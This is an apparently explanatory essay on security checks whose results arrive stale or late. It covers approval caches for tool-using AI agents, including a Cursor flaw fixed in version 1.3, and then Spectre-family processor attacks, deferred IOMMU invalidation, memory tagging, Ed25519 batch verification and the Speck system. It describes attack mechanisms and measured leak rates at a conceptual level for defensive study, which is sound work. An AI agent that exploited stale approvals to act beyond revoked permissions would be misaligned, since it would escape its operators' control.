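Charikov and colleagues reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not specifically mention the flaw, but the team tested the new version and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request.

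*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many approval requests tire people out and lead to broad "remember my approval" permissions, while too few leave outdated permissions in force. Cursor's fix seems a sensible compromise because it asks again only when the answer might have changed.

### What a safe cache needs

A safe cache needs a complete key, a rule for discarding old entries and a stated limit on how old an answer can be.

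Developers need to choose the cache key carefully, because a key that leaves out a relevant detail still works in most tests. AWS's *Configure an API Gateway Lambda authorizer* tells developers who turn on caching to write an access policy that suits every operation in the service. If they want different rules for different operations, they have to include the path and the type of operation in the key. Otherwise the gateway can apply a policy written for one request to another.

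Some AI guardrails also cache verdicts. The cache key in Cisco's *Verdict cache* includes the kind of check, the AI model that judges the text, whether the text is a prompt, a reply or a tool call, and the full content. For some checks on tool calls, the content is the tool's name and arguments. Approval of an agent's action likewise needs to cover the action's exact arguments. NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache* describes a slightly looser match for NeMo Guardrails, which treats prompts as identical if they differ only in the amount of spacing. This is sound only if that difference doesn't affect the verdict, which is probably true of ordinary prose.

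The simplest way to discard cached entries is to let them expire after a fixed time. This needs no communication, but a revoked permission stays in effect until its entry expires. Invalidation is faster because the system removes the entry as soon as the permission changes. But the removal message can arrive late or get lost, so an expiry time is still useful as well.

Invalidation can also come too early. Suppose a server starts a check and reads that Bob has access. Alice then removes Bob, and the system clears his entry from the cache. If the server then finishes its check and stores "allow", the outdated verdict enters the cache after the entry was cleared. A version number can prevent this. The system raises the number whenever permissions change, the server records the number before it starts the check, and the cache rejects any entry whose number is not current. Cisco's entries carry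 such a number, called a generation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes the same for agents. The component that enforces permissions rejects an authorisation if its "authority epoch" doesn't match the current one. Looking up one number usually takes much less work than repeating the whole check, but the component has to look it up afresh, because a cached version number can also be out of date.

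The limit on staleness should be a real maximum. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that a change to an access policy typically takes two minutes to spread through the system, but can take "7 minutes or longer". Removing somebody from a group can take hours or longer, and is generally slower than adding them. These figures are useful for planning, but they have no upper limit, so an administrator who has just removed a dangerous account cannot use them to determine when it will lose access everywhere.

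For software that acts quickly, it may be better to limit a permission by number of uses than by time. An AI agent making 100 requests a second could get 30,000 wrongful approvals from a 300-second cache, whereas a permission valid for 50 uses allows at most 50. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists use limits among its defences, and *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) includes them in its design. The latter compares revoking an agent's permission to keeping copies of the same data consistent across a computer's processors, and derives staleness limits for four ways of revoking permissions. The evidence for them so far comes from simulations.

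Even a short limit on how long a verdict can be reused cannot undo what an agent did before the limit expired. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access cannot recall information someone has already received. It suggests recording which version of a permission authorised each operation. After a revocation, operators could then find the actions that relied on the old permission and reverse any that still can be.

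## When a processor acts before the check is settled: speculative execution

A cached verdict may be out of date, but it comes from a finished check. Modern processors often act before a check finishes, and discard the work if the check fails. Until 2018, engineers generally thought this affected only speed, because the program produces the same results as if the processor had waited.

### Why processors guess

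Programs contain many branches, points where the next instruction depends on a condition. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Spectre Attacks* that if the condition depends on a value in main memory, the value can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. While it waits, the processor predicts the outcome from how earlier branches went. It saves a checkpoint of its registers (the small stores that hold the values it is working on) and executes the instructions on the predicted path.

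When the value arrives, the processor checks its guess. If the guess was right, it keeps the work; otherwise it restores the registers from the checkpoint and takes the other path, having lost about as much time as it would have by waiting. If the wait is 300 cycles and 95% of guesses are right, speculation saves up to 285 cycles per wait on average. Designers are reluctant to give it up because of this saving.

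The processor may run instructions early, but it holds back their results and makes them official only in the program's order, after all earlier instructions have finished. This looks just like the online shop holding back a refund.

### What rollback leaves behind

Suppose a program keeps a table of ten entries, and users ask for an entry by number. Before it reads anything, the program checks that the number is in range (a bounds check), because the memory beyond the table may hold somebody's password. If a user asks for entry 5,000 after a long run of valid requests, the processor predicts that this request is valid too, and reads the memory where entry 5,000 would be before the check has finished. When the check shows that the number is out of range, the processor discards what it read, and the program never receives the value.

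However, reading from memory also copies data into the cache, a small, fast store inside the processor, and the rollback does not undo that. If the discarded work used the secret value to decide which memory to read next, the contents of the cache now depend on the secret. Cached data arrives faster than other data, so another program on the same processor can work out the secret by timing memory reads. This attack is called Spectre variant 1. Kocher and colleagues used Spectre attacks to read the entire memory of a test program they had written, and a JavaScript version read data from the browser that was running it. They confirmed the weakness on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm.

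The bounds check was present and correct, and the processor obeyed it. What failed was precedence. The designers had in effect placed the release point at the moment when results become official, but one effect had already escaped through the cache. Rollback protects a secret only if it covers everything an observer can see:

C ∩ O ⊆ R

Here C is everything the discarded work changed, O is everything an observer can measure, and R is everything the rollback restores. The cache was in C and O but not in R. Engineers can fix this by making the rollback restore more, letting speculative work change less, or preventing observers from measuring what it changes.

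Meltdown, disclosed at the same time as Spectre, let an ordinary program on Intel processors read the memory of the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, in the brief period before the processor raised an error for the illegal access. The attack did not require a wrongly predicted branch, and the main patch for Meltdown did not protect against Spectre.

*SKYFALL*, a paper due at a 2027 security conference, examines another guess, which AMD processors make when they look for data in the cache. Checking the full address takes time, so the processor first predicts the data's position from a short code derived from the address. Two addresses can share a code, and software can then briefly access data from an address it has no right to read. The researchers recovered data from virtual machines that are supposed to stay secret even from the company operating the computer. The attacker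 needs high privileges on that computer, so the flaw mainly matters to cloud customers who do not want to trust their provider. AMD assigned it the identifier CVE-2026-40671.

### The price of waiting

The simplest way to restore the order is a fence, an instruction that makes the processor wait until earlier work has settled. Yan, Choi and colleagues, in *InvisiSpec*, estimated the cost in 2018 by simulating 33 standard test workloads. They compared fences with their own design, InvisiSpec, which lets the processor keep guessing but hides the traces. For a program that takes 100 seconds on an unprotected processor, their averages work out as follows:

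| Threat | With fences | With InvisiSpec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly predicted branches | 174 seconds | 121 seconds |
| Any read the processor might later discard | 308 seconds | 172 seconds |

Fences slowed programs by 74% when defending against the narrower threat and by 208% against the broader one, while InvisiSpec slowed them by 21% and 72%. Defending against the broader threat slows programs more because a read stays risky for longer. The processor must wait until nothing earlier, such as an error or an interruption, could still cause it to discard the read, whereas for the narrower threat it only has to wait until the branches before the read are settled.

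InvisiSpec places data from risky reads in a separate buffer and leaves the cache unchanged. Once a read is safe, the processor repeats it normally. Another part of the processor may change the original data while the copy sits in the buffer, so InvisiSpec sometimes has to compare the second reading with the first and discard the work if they differ.

Even this design hides only some of the traces. It covers the data caches and a related store of address translations, but not, for example, competition for the processor's arithmetic units. Yan and colleagues mention an attack called NetSpectre, in which speculative work switched on a dormant part of the processor and made later instructions faster. An observer can measure that speedup without using the cache.

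Current defences are mostly narrower and slow programs down much less. For variant 1, programmers usually put a fence after a sensitive branch, or use masking, which forces a number into the permitted range even while the processor is guessing. This avoids slowing down the whole program, but somebody has to find all the sensitive places. In *dfence*, Davoli, Bognar and colleagues (2026) describe one widely known software protection as effective against this type of attack but limited in scope, and say the extra bookkeeping can be burdensome and prone to error. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (2026), a response to a researcher's tool for finding vulnerable code, says existing guidance remains effective. Both can be right, since a repair can work wherever programmers apply it and still be missing from places they overlooked.

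### Keeping other people's predictions out

Another version of the attack, Spectre variant 2, uses branches whose destination is calculated as the program runs. The processor predicts the destination from a table of recent ones. In experiments on an Intel chip, Kocher and colleagues found that the table identified a branch by only the last 20 bits of its address, which is the same flaw as an incomplete cache key. Branches in two different programs could therefore share an entry. An attacker's program could fill in a destination that the processor would then briefly follow while running kernel code, executing instructions in an order nobody intended.

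The dominant defence in today's systems, according to Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU*, is to clean the predictor or to separate one program's predictions from another's. In a Linux patch discussion archived by Patchew (2025), engineers describe a hardware control on newer Intel chips as having low overhead, and advise against using a longer software clean-up on older chips that don't need it. They also argue that one clean-up can do without its fence, because the switch from the kernel back to an ordinary program already makes the processor wait. This is a sensible way to speed up a safety measure, because the engineers identified what else would guarantee the order of operations before removing the fence.

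*Branch History Injection*, a 2022 paper, showed that the first versions of this separation from Intel and Arm isolated the stored destinations but not the record of recent branches, which also influences predictions. Intel then recommended clearing or isolating that record as well. Researchers later found flaws in the timing of the repairs.

### Branch Privilege Injection: the update arrives late

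Intel's processors label each prediction with its privilege level to prevent an ordinary program's predictions from influencing the kernel. But the predictor updates in the background, slightly after a branch runs, and by then the processor may have switched from the program to the kernel.

In *Branch Privilege Injection*, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025) showed that this delay lets an ordinary program create predictions carrying the kernel's label, even though the label is supposed to tie a prediction to its origin. They found similar failures between a virtual machine and the software that hosts it, and across a barrier meant to clear old predictions. On fully updated Linux systems, their attack could read any kernel memory on six generations of Intel processors, at 5.6 kilobytes a second on one of them.

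heise's *Intel*, an article on the German technology site, reports that Intel's list of affected chips begins with eighth-generation Core processors and second-generation Xeon Scalable server processors, though not every variant works on every chip. Intel repaired the flaw with microcode, low-level instructions that a company can update after selling the processor.

The microcode update slowed processors only slightly. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) puts the update's effect on standard benchmarks within normal variation between runs. The ETH team, quoted in HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*, measured a slowdown of up to 2.7% on Alder Lake, a generation of Intel chips. The team also tried several software fixes, with overheads of 1.6% to 8.3% depending on the chip. The two microcode figures don't really conflict, because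 2.7% is the worst result and Intel was describing typical workloads. Both are far below the 74% for fences in the 2018 simulations, but the comparison is imperfect because the microcode closes one route, while the simulated fences guarded against every wrongly predicted branch.

### TONTOU: the gap after the clean-up

Trujillo and Yan, at MIT, examined what happens between cleaning the predictor and using it. The clean-up works perfectly, but if anything can put bad predictions back before the kernel uses the predictor, the kernel may still act on them. Trujillo and Yan named this problem TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use", after TOCTOU.

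On AMD chips, Linux keeps this gap extremely short with a defence called Safe RET, which inserts a harmless prediction just before each return, the instruction that takes the processor back to where it was before a subroutine. On the Zen 2 generation, the gap is two instructions long. But processors constantly pause to handle interrupts, such as a timer going off, and ordinary Linux programs can set timers precisely enough for an interrupt to land inside the gap. The MIT researchers combined such an interrupt with an older AMD flaw, Inception, to make the interrupt leave a prediction of their choice. Engineers had assumed that an interrupt would at worst add some random noise, because the code that handles it belongs to the kernel.

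The Hacker News (2026) gives the rates at which they caused wrong predictions in kernel code. The last column is one divided by the rate:

| Processor | Success rate | Average tries per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD Zen 2 | 0.75% | 133 |
| Intel Arrow Lake | 0.22% | 455 |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | 0.037% | About 2,700 |
| AMD Zen 4 | None seen | – |

These odds are low, but an attacker can keep trying. The researchers also raised them by slowing the processor down at the critical point, as the ExpRace team did with races inside operating systems. On Zen 2 they built a complete attack, which read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with about 92% accuracy. It found the file that holds the system's scrambled passwords in five of ten attempts, taking 18 minutes on average. They did not build one for Intel.

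The obvious repair is to clean the predictor again after the interrupt. Trujillo and Yan think this could work on AMD but might backfire on some Intel chips, because their Intel technique depends on the interrupt leaving the branch record in the same state each time, and another clean-up would make that state even more predictable. A newer Intel instruction should help on recent chips. The kernel could also block interrupts during the gap, but it would have to do so at every protected return, and the researchers say the overhead is unclear. Where the clean-up happens only once, on entering the kernel, interrupts would have to stay off the whole time the kernel was running, which they consider infeasible.

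Linux developers chose a different fix for Safe RET. If an interrupt lands in the gap between the clean-up and the return, the kernel now adjusts its state as though the return had already happened, so the processor has no return left to mispredict. The kernel therefore does not need to repeat the clean-up, and the fix adds work only when an interrupt lands in that gap. The Hacker News dates the change to 2 June 2026, about four months after the researchers reported the problem to AMD and Intel.

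AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected, but says the researcher demonstrated the behaviour only on the first two generations. It attributes the problem to how Linux implements the defence. The bulletin does not identify the Linux patch, so, as The Hacker News points out, administrators had to know the patch's name to find out whether their machines had it. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* says users can get the fix through a normal operating system update.

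### Branch Target Reuse: predictions that outlive the code

Some software writes new machine code while it runs. Web browsers do this with JavaScript because code tailored to the processor runs faster. The software later deletes this code and reuses the memory for other code. If the processor still has a prediction pointing into the old code, it can jump to the same address and start partway through the new code, at a point not meant as a starting point.

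*Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by the security research group VUSec, explains that processors make sure they eventually run the current code but do not necessarily remove old predictions. This is a failure of freshness. The prediction was correct when the processor stored it, but nothing invalidated it when the code changed. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, names all three chip families as exposed.

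VUSec's example from GraalVM, an Oracle system for running programs in several languages, shows how this can defeat a check. In its strictest mode, GraalVM masks every memory access by untrusted code so that the code cannot reach outside its own area. The mask comes just before the read, but a stale prediction can make the processor briefly skip the mask and go straight to the read. In VUSec's tests, GraalVM's own background activity wiped the old predictions before the researchers could use them. They do not think that obstacle is fundamental, and Oracle has deployed a fix.

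In Firefox, old predictions survived on Intel chips, and VUSec estimated a leak of tens of bytes a second, but a full browser attack would need more work. The group did build a complete attack on Linux, which read memory at eight bytes a second on modern Intel processors despite all enabled protections. It targeted a kernel feature that turns small filter programs into machine code. Seccomp, which checks system calls, uses such filters, so the attack went through code that exists to enforce a safety check.

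INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64508* (2026) reproduces the kernel developers' explanation that Linux saved space by packing many small filter programs into larger blocks of memory and reusing the gaps left by programs that had been removed. Reusing memory and remembering branch destinations are both reasonable optimisations, but the flaw required both. Linux now clears the predictions before it reuses such memory. According to VUSec, it does so on every processor core and tries to avoid reusing that memory because each clearing takes time. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026), on the companion fix, gives a severity of 5.5 out of 10 and adds that Linux skips the clearing where another Spectre defence already protects the jump.

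The chip companies told VUSec that the processor already offers a way to clear predictions and that software should use it. That fairly describes the repair, but it leaves every developer of a code-generating system to discover that predictions must be cleared when memory is reused.

### How much the danger matters in practice

Intel said in its 2025 announcement that it was not aware of any real-world use of this family of flaws. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) says much the same about interrupt injection on Intel processors, and adds that existing guidance covers it. Arm told The Hacker News that its existing guidance addresses the risks. These are reasonable grounds for not overstating the danger. An attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, and someone who can do that will often have easier ways to steal data.

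Trujillo and Yan reply that an attack needs a wrong prediction and one other ingredient, which earlier research has already found in kernels, so they believe a complete attack on Intel is possible. They also point out that Intel's guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default protections did not stop the technique. In a comment on Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64507 kernel* (2026), Akiyoshi Kurita similarly argues that Branch Target Reuse is more than a theoretical concern because it recovers the administrator's scrambled password within minutes.

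The speed of an attack matters less than one might think. Semiconductor Engineering (2025) reproduces the abstract of a paper on another attack, VMScape, in which a rented virtual machine reads the memory of the software hosting it. At the speeds that researchers measured, ignoring errors and the time needed to find the right data:

| Attack | Processor | Bytes per second | Time to read 100 bytes | Time to read a megabyte |
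| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branch Privilege Injection | Intel Raptor Cove | About 5,700 | Under 0.1 seconds | 3 minutes |
| VMScape | AMD Zen 4 | 32 | 3 seconds | 9 hours |
| Branch Target Reuse | Intel, unspecified | 8 | 13 seconds | 35 hours |
| Interrupt injection | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 | 18 seconds | 51 hours |

At eight bytes a second, an attacker could not practically copy a customer database but could still read a password or encryption key, because these are short. In the slower attacks, finding the secret usually takes much longer than reading it.

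The lack of known attacks is also weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for most flaws. Discarded reads do not appear in a program's results or ordinary logs, so a victim might learn that a password had leaked without learning how. Companies therefore cannot rely on noticing these attacks. This does not show that secret attacks are happening, and the effort involved makes copycat attacks by criminals unlikely.

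The risk seems greatest in systems built to run strangers' code, such as web browsers and shared cloud services. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* describes a demonstration in which researchers extracted a login token from Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code from many customers. Cloudflare's monitor looked for signs of such attacks and isolated suspicious programs, but the researchers' program ran for hours, and its heavy network traffic made the warning signal look normal. The program finished leaking the token before it was isolated. Cloudflare has since improved the monitor and added hardware barriers around each customer's memory, which do not depend on detecting an attack in time.

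## When checks run late: batching, asynchronous reporting and held output

A processor that executes instructions speculatively runs ahead of its checks by a fraction of a microsecond. Operating systems and other software sometimes run ahead for milliseconds, because their checks take longer. A check is late if its result arrives, or takes effect, after the system has continued without it. Whether a late check can still prevent harm depends on what the system releases in the meantime.

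### Taking back a device's access to memory

Network cards and disks can read and write a computer's memory directly, without involving the processor. This is fast, but a faulty or hijacked device could read secrets or overwrite the operating system. Most modern computers therefore have an IOMMU (input–output memory management unit), which checks each of these accesses. Before a packet arrives, the operating system gives the network card permission to use a region of memory called a buffer. Once the packet is there, the system withdraws the permission and reads the packet.

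The IOMMU keeps recent permissions in a small cache, so withdrawing one takes two steps. The operating system deletes the permission from its own table, then tells the IOMMU to drop the cached copy. Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir (2016) report in *True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks* that the second step takes about 2,000 processor cycles on one Intel chip, and that only one core can do it at a time.

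In strict mode, Linux deletes the device's permission to access the memory and clears the cached copies of that permission before it uses the packet. In deferred mode, also called lazy mode, it deletes the permission and carries on, then clears the cached copies in batches, after collecting 250 of them or after 10 milliseconds, whichever comes first. Until then, the device can still reach memory it no longer has permission to access.

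The length of this window depends on the traffic. At 1.7 million packets a second, the rate the researchers give for a fast network card, 250 withdrawals take about 0.15 ms. When traffic is light, the window can last the full 10 ms, although batching then saves little. Some designs give each processor core its own list to avoid queues. If 16 cores split the 1.7 million packets a second evenly and each list held 250 entries, each list would take about 2.4 ms to fill.

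During that time, a hijacked card could alter a packet that the firewall had already inspected and passed. The operating system might also reuse the buffer for private data, which the card could then read. Markuze and colleagues did not build an attack, but a bug in their own software overwrote a buffer within 10 microseconds of the withdrawal, and Linux crashed.

The researchers also measured how fast a server could receive data under each arrangement, using improved versions of Linux's two modes. As a share of the speed with no protection, their ratios for large messages work out as follows:

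| Arrangement | One core | 16 cores | Device's access after withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 100% | 100% | Unlimited |
| Deferred | About 69% | About 100% | Continues for a while |
| Strict | About 38% | About 20% | None |
| Copying | 76% | About 100% | None to the real buffer |

With 16 cores, strict mode cut speed by about four-fifths, mostly because of queueing. Each packet waited roughly 70 microseconds for its core's turn, while clearing the cached permission took only 2.7 microseconds. Malka, Amit and Tsafrir had already found in *Efficient Intra-Operating System Protection Against Harmful DMAs* that slow hardware was not the only reason strict mode was slow in Linux. Inefficient software around a safety check can therefore cause part of the slowdown that seems to come from the check itself.

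The researchers devised the copying design themselves. The device gets permanent access to a set of spare buffers, and the operating system copies each packet from those buffers into its own memory. This resembles the Xen repair, in which a privileged program checks and uses a private copy. Because the device's access is never withdrawn, there is no withdrawal that could run late. Copying a 1,500-byte packet took 0.11 microseconds, compared with 0.61 for clearing a cached permission on a single core.

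Copying works less well for outgoing data, which the system can hand to the card in blocks of up to 64 kilobytes. On one core, copying these blocks made the design 10% to 20% slower than the others. On 16 cores, it used up to 60% more processor time than running with no protection. For very large buffers, the researchers suggest copying only the two ends and using strict withdrawal for the middle, since large transfers happen less often.

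*DAMN* (Markuze, Smolyar and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, argues that protecting each packet at the moment of withdrawal is "needlessly constraining", because the device doesn't have to lose the ability to change data until the operating system has read it.

Linux still uses deferred mode by default on most PCs and servers. It is the default for Intel and AMD processors and for IBM mainframes, while strict mode is the default elsewhere. According to the Linux kernel's */linux/drivers/iommu/Kconfig*, devices that the system treats as untrusted always use strict mode. Linux also copies their data through separate buffers, because the IOMMU protects memory in whole pages and a page can contain unrelated data.

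The defaults differ for historical reasons, according to a note on the Linux kernel's *iommu* settings by Murphy, an Arm engineer. The AMD and Intel drivers have used deferred mode since 2008, and when somebody changes that, people ask why their systems are slower. Most Arm systems started in strict mode, and Murphy did not want to reduce isolation there in a way that "may go unnoticed by users who expect otherwise". Others have accepted weaker isolation on Arm in exchange for speed. Righi, in *iommu*, proposed deferred mode in 2020 as the default for a version of Ubuntu built for Amazon's cloud, and openEuler's *iommu* proposes it for another version of Linux.

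Deferred mode seems reasonable for a server whose owner trusts its hardware, since an attacker must first take control of a device. The exception for untrusted devices reduces the remaining risk, but a network card that an attacker hijacks through a firmware flaw may still count as trusted.

### Memory tags that report afterwards

Many attacks on phones and computers exploit memory errors, such as a program writing past the end of its buffer or using memory it has already freed. In 2019 the chip designer Arm published the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), which lets a processor detect these errors. Each piece of memory gets a secret tag, and a program's request to use it must carry the same tag. If the tags differ, the processor reports an error, which normally stops the program.

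In MTE's synchronous mode, the processor stops a bad access as it happens, while in asynchronous mode it lets the access go ahead and reports the error later. Asynchronous checking slows programs less, but Jamf's *MTE as a microscope* explains that it is less useful for finding the exact instruction at fault.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, published in September 2025, rejects the asynchronous mode because it leaves "a race window open for attackers". Apple's system always checks synchronously. According to Jamf, Google's Pixel phones use asynchronous mode in the kernel and a mixture of modes elsewhere.

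Apple's reasoning is sound when tags are used to defend against attackers. An attacker may need only one bad write, and stopping the program afterwards does not undo what that write made possible. The reasoning does not apply to every use of tags, because a developer looking for bugs still learns about the error from a late report.

An operating system could reduce this risk by checking for a pending report before carrying out a program's next request, such as a request to send data. The bad write would already have happened, but its effects would stay inside the program. This would not work if the program shared memory with another program. It also would not protect the kernel from its own bad accesses, because the kernel itself would have to contain the effects.

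Apple devoted a lot of processor area, speed and memory to synchronous checking, and planned the chip around the number of tag checks that its software would need. It also reduced that number. Its software already keeps different types of data in separate pages of memory, so the tags only have to protect small items of the same type from one another. The feature is available on Apple's A19 and M5 processors or later.

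Apple reports "minimal performance impact" without giving a figure. Its security researchers tried to adapt earlier real attacks to the new system but could not rebuild any of them. They tested the entire package, so their result does not isolate the benefit of synchronous checking. Apple was also evaluating its own product, although it had employed people to attack the design for five years.

Even a synchronous tag check can leak the tag if the processor speculates. If the result of the check affects the timing of work that the processor later discards, an attacker may be able to work out the tag from that timing. Apple says that published research found this weakness in Pixel phones, and that it designed its own chips so that tags cannot influence speculation.

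### When a batch gives a different answer

Batching can change a verdict as well as delay it. Digital signatures, for example, let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. A server that receives many signatures can check them together and share some of the calculations. According to the documentation for ed25519_zebra, software for a widely used type of signature called Ed25519, a batch check shows only whether all the signatures are valid, without giving a separate result for each one. This takes less computation overall, but every signature has to wait for the whole batch, and a failure does not reveal which signature was bad.

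A system can verify message signatures in a batch and still finish the check before it acts, as long as it acts on none of the messages until the batch has passed. However, some signatures can pass in a batch and fail when checked individually.

Ed25519 uses points on a mathematical curve, which people can add together to get other points. A signature contains a point R and a number s. The signer's public key is a point A, B is a fixed point that everyone knows, and h is a number calculated from the message, R and A. One way to check a single signature is to test whether:

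sB = R + hA

A few points on the curve have the unusual property that eight copies of them add up to zero, rather as eight steps of three hours bring a clock back to where it started. A dishonest signer can add such a point, T, to R and calculate the rest of the signature as usual. The two sides then differ by T, so the check fails. But the standards also mention a second test, which multiplies everything by eight:

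8sB = 8R + 8hA

Since 8T is zero, the extra point disappears and the signature passes. The batch check in ed25519_zebra also multiplies by eight. It gives each signature i a random number zᵢ and tests a single sum:

8(Σ zᵢsᵢ)B = 8 Σ zᵢRᵢ + 8 Σ zᵢhᵢAᵢ

The random numbers make it extremely unlikely that errors in two bad signatures will cancel out. But if a library uses the first equation for single signatures and this one for batches, it will accept the dishonest signature in a batch and reject it alone. Even without the eights, the extra point becomes zT, which is zero whenever z is a multiple of eight. If it takes eight copies of T to reach zero, the signature would still pass in a batch about one time in eight.

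Cryptographers knew informally that batch and single signature checks could disagree, but nobody had set out the problem precisely before *Taming the many EdDSAs* (Chalkias, Garillot and Nikolaenko, 2020). The paper analysed these mismatches and tested popular Ed25519 libraries with unusual signatures. Most of the libraries did not comply with the latest recommendations.

The mismatch is dangerous when many computers have to agree on which signatures are valid, as in a blockchain, where they keep a shared record of transactions. It does not let a stranger forge somebody's signature. Cinal and Sobolewski (2025), in *On cofactored verification of EdDSA signatures*, note that the scheme's designers showed both equations to be safe against forgery.

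Cinal and Sobolewski imagine a network in which computers with 60% of the processing power accept a dishonest signature and the rest reject it. The network could split, and an attacker would then need only about 30% of the original power to dominate the larger part, compared with more than half to dominate the undivided network. The computers in this example disagree because they use different software libraries, not because of batching. Unclear standards, like batching, can therefore cause this kind of disagreement.

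The opposite mismatch caused trouble in Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Tor's software checked signatures in a batch and, if the batch failed, checked them one by one to find the bad one. Kadianakis explains in *Disable ed25519-donna's batch verification* that the two checks used different equations, so every signature could pass individually after the batch had failed. The programmers had assumed this was impossible, and the software shut itself down when it happened. The Tor Project's *TROVE-2021-007* rates the problem high severity because it seemed possible to crash any computer in the network remotely. The Tor Project fixed the problem by turning off batch verification.

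A better repair, where everyone can adopt it, is to agree on one definition of a valid signature. ed25519_zebra follows the ZIP215 specification, which guarantees that batch and single checks always agree, so it can keep the speed gain from batching.

### Speck: letting the program run ahead

Nightingale and colleagues built Speck, a system that runs security checks late but still lets them prevent harm. They consider Speck as secure as running the checks in sequence if nobody outside the system can see a result that the sequential version could not have produced. Internally, the program may do things in a different order.

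Speck runs the original program on one processor core without the security checks. At regular intervals, it copies the program to another core, where the copy repeats the same stretch of work with the checks switched on. The original keeps running in the meantime, so copies on different cores can check several stretches at the same time.

This only works if each copy does exactly what the original did. The original might read a file or the system clock, and a copy that read it again could get a different result and take another execution path. The check would then cover work the original never did, which would be a binding failure. Speck therefore records what the original receives from the operating system and gives each copy the same results.

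While the checks are running, an underlying system called Speculator tracks what the original program has affected. Suppose the program writes a file and a photo editor opens it. Both the file and the photo editor now depend on an unfinished check. Speculator records how to undo each change. If the check fails, it restores the file and returns the photo editor to its earlier state. But it shuts down the program that failed the check, as an ordinary security check probably would.

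Speculator cannot undo effects outside the computer, so it holds output to the screen or network until all the checks that the output depends on have passed. If the program tries to do something that Speculator can neither undo nor hold, the program has to stop and wait. Speculator blocks requests to the operating system by default and lets only specific ones through, so an operation that its designers forgot would slow the program rather than make it less safe.

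The team calls each of these 25 to 50 ms stretches an epoch. The system holds an epoch's output until the whole epoch has passed its checks. For example, if a check makes the program eight times slower, a 50 ms epoch takes 400 ms to check. Output from the start of the epoch appears 400 ms later, although a sequential check would have released it almost immediately. With enough free cores, though, the program can start a new epoch every 50 ms and get much more done overall.

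If a check fails partway through an epoch, Speck also discards harmless output from earlier in that epoch, which a sequential check would have released. The researchers planned to remove this difference by rerunning the program up to the point of failure.

They tested three checks. One looked for a piece of sensitive data leaking into a video player's memory. Another scanned files for viruses whenever a program closed them, using a workload that resembled a mail server's. The last was taint analysis, again on the video player. The table gives the speed with Speck relative to the same kind of check run in sequence:

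| Check | 4 cores | 8 cores | Does each check need earlier results? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive data | 4 times | 7.5 times | No |
| Virus scanning | 3.3 times | 2.8 times | No |
| Taint analysis | 1.6 times | 2 times | Yes |

The search for sensitive data gained the most because its checks are independent, so each extra core can run another one. Virus scans are also independent, but their speed rose and fell as the researchers added cores to the larger machine. They suspect the cores were competing for memory access.

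Taint analysis is harder to divide because each check needs to know which data earlier checks marked as untrusted. In Speck, the copies work out in parallel how each instruction moves data, then one core goes through the results in order and looks for attacks. The copies also remove steps that later ones make irrelevant, which shortens the list of data movements by a factor of about six. The analysis ran twice as fast as the sequential version, but the video player still ran at fewer than ten frames a second, too slow for watching a film, compared with 175 without any check.

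The team ran the eight-core tests without Speculator because it did not work on the operating system that the larger machine needed. The results therefore show how much faster the checks run in parallel, but leave out the overhead of tracking effects and undoing them. Earlier work had put that overhead at a few per cent or less, and the team confirmed this for Speck by running the four-core tests with and without Speculator. The eight-core speed-ups are therefore probably about right, although they were not measured on a complete working system.

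Speck's guarantee also assumes that the program running ahead cannot interfere with the kernel's recording of events or tracking of effects. An attacker may already control that program, since it has not been checked yet. Speck does not protect against attacks that would take over the kernel even with a sequential check.

Speck could not handle programs that run on several cores and share memory, because it would have to record each access to that memory, which could be extremely slow. This is a serious restriction, since many modern programs use several cores. Speck also did not support programs that bypass the operating system, for example by reading the processor's clock directly.

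Spectre suggests another gap, which researchers did not know about in 2008. Speculator follows effects that pass through the operating system, but a program can also leave traces in the processor's cache. A program running ahead of its check could perhaps use those traces to pass a secret to another program, and undoing its changes to files would not reverse the leak.

### Saying "saved" only when it is true

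Speculator can also hold output until data has reached a disk. According to *Speculative Execution Within A Commodity Operating System* (Nightingale, 2007), programs usually save data either synchronously, waiting until it is on the disk, or asynchronously, continuing immediately. With asynchronous writing, the operating system may delay the write by 30 seconds, and a power cut in that time can destroy data that the program might already have told its user was saved.

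Nightingale argues that guarantees "need only be provided to users and not applications". If a program briefly proceeds as though its data is safe when it isn't, this causes harm only once someone outside the program relies on it, for example by deleting the original photo after seeing the word "saved".

*Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) applied this idea in a Linux file system called xsyncfs. A program continues as soon as it requests a write, but the operating system holds any output that depends on the write until the data is on the disk. If the power fails first, the data is lost, but so is any message saying it was saved. The paper calls this external synchrony, because an outside observer cannot tell the result from ordinary synchronous writing.

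Suppose a program saves 20 small files and then displays "done". Preparing each file takes 1 ms and writing it takes 10 ms, so synchronous writing takes 220 ms. With asynchronous writing, "done" appears after 20 ms, perhaps long before the files are safe. With external synchrony, the program also finishes in 20 ms, but "done" appears only once the files are safe, which is after 30 ms if the system can write them all together in 10 ms. Databases save time in a similar way by putting several transactions into one disk write, a technique called group commit.

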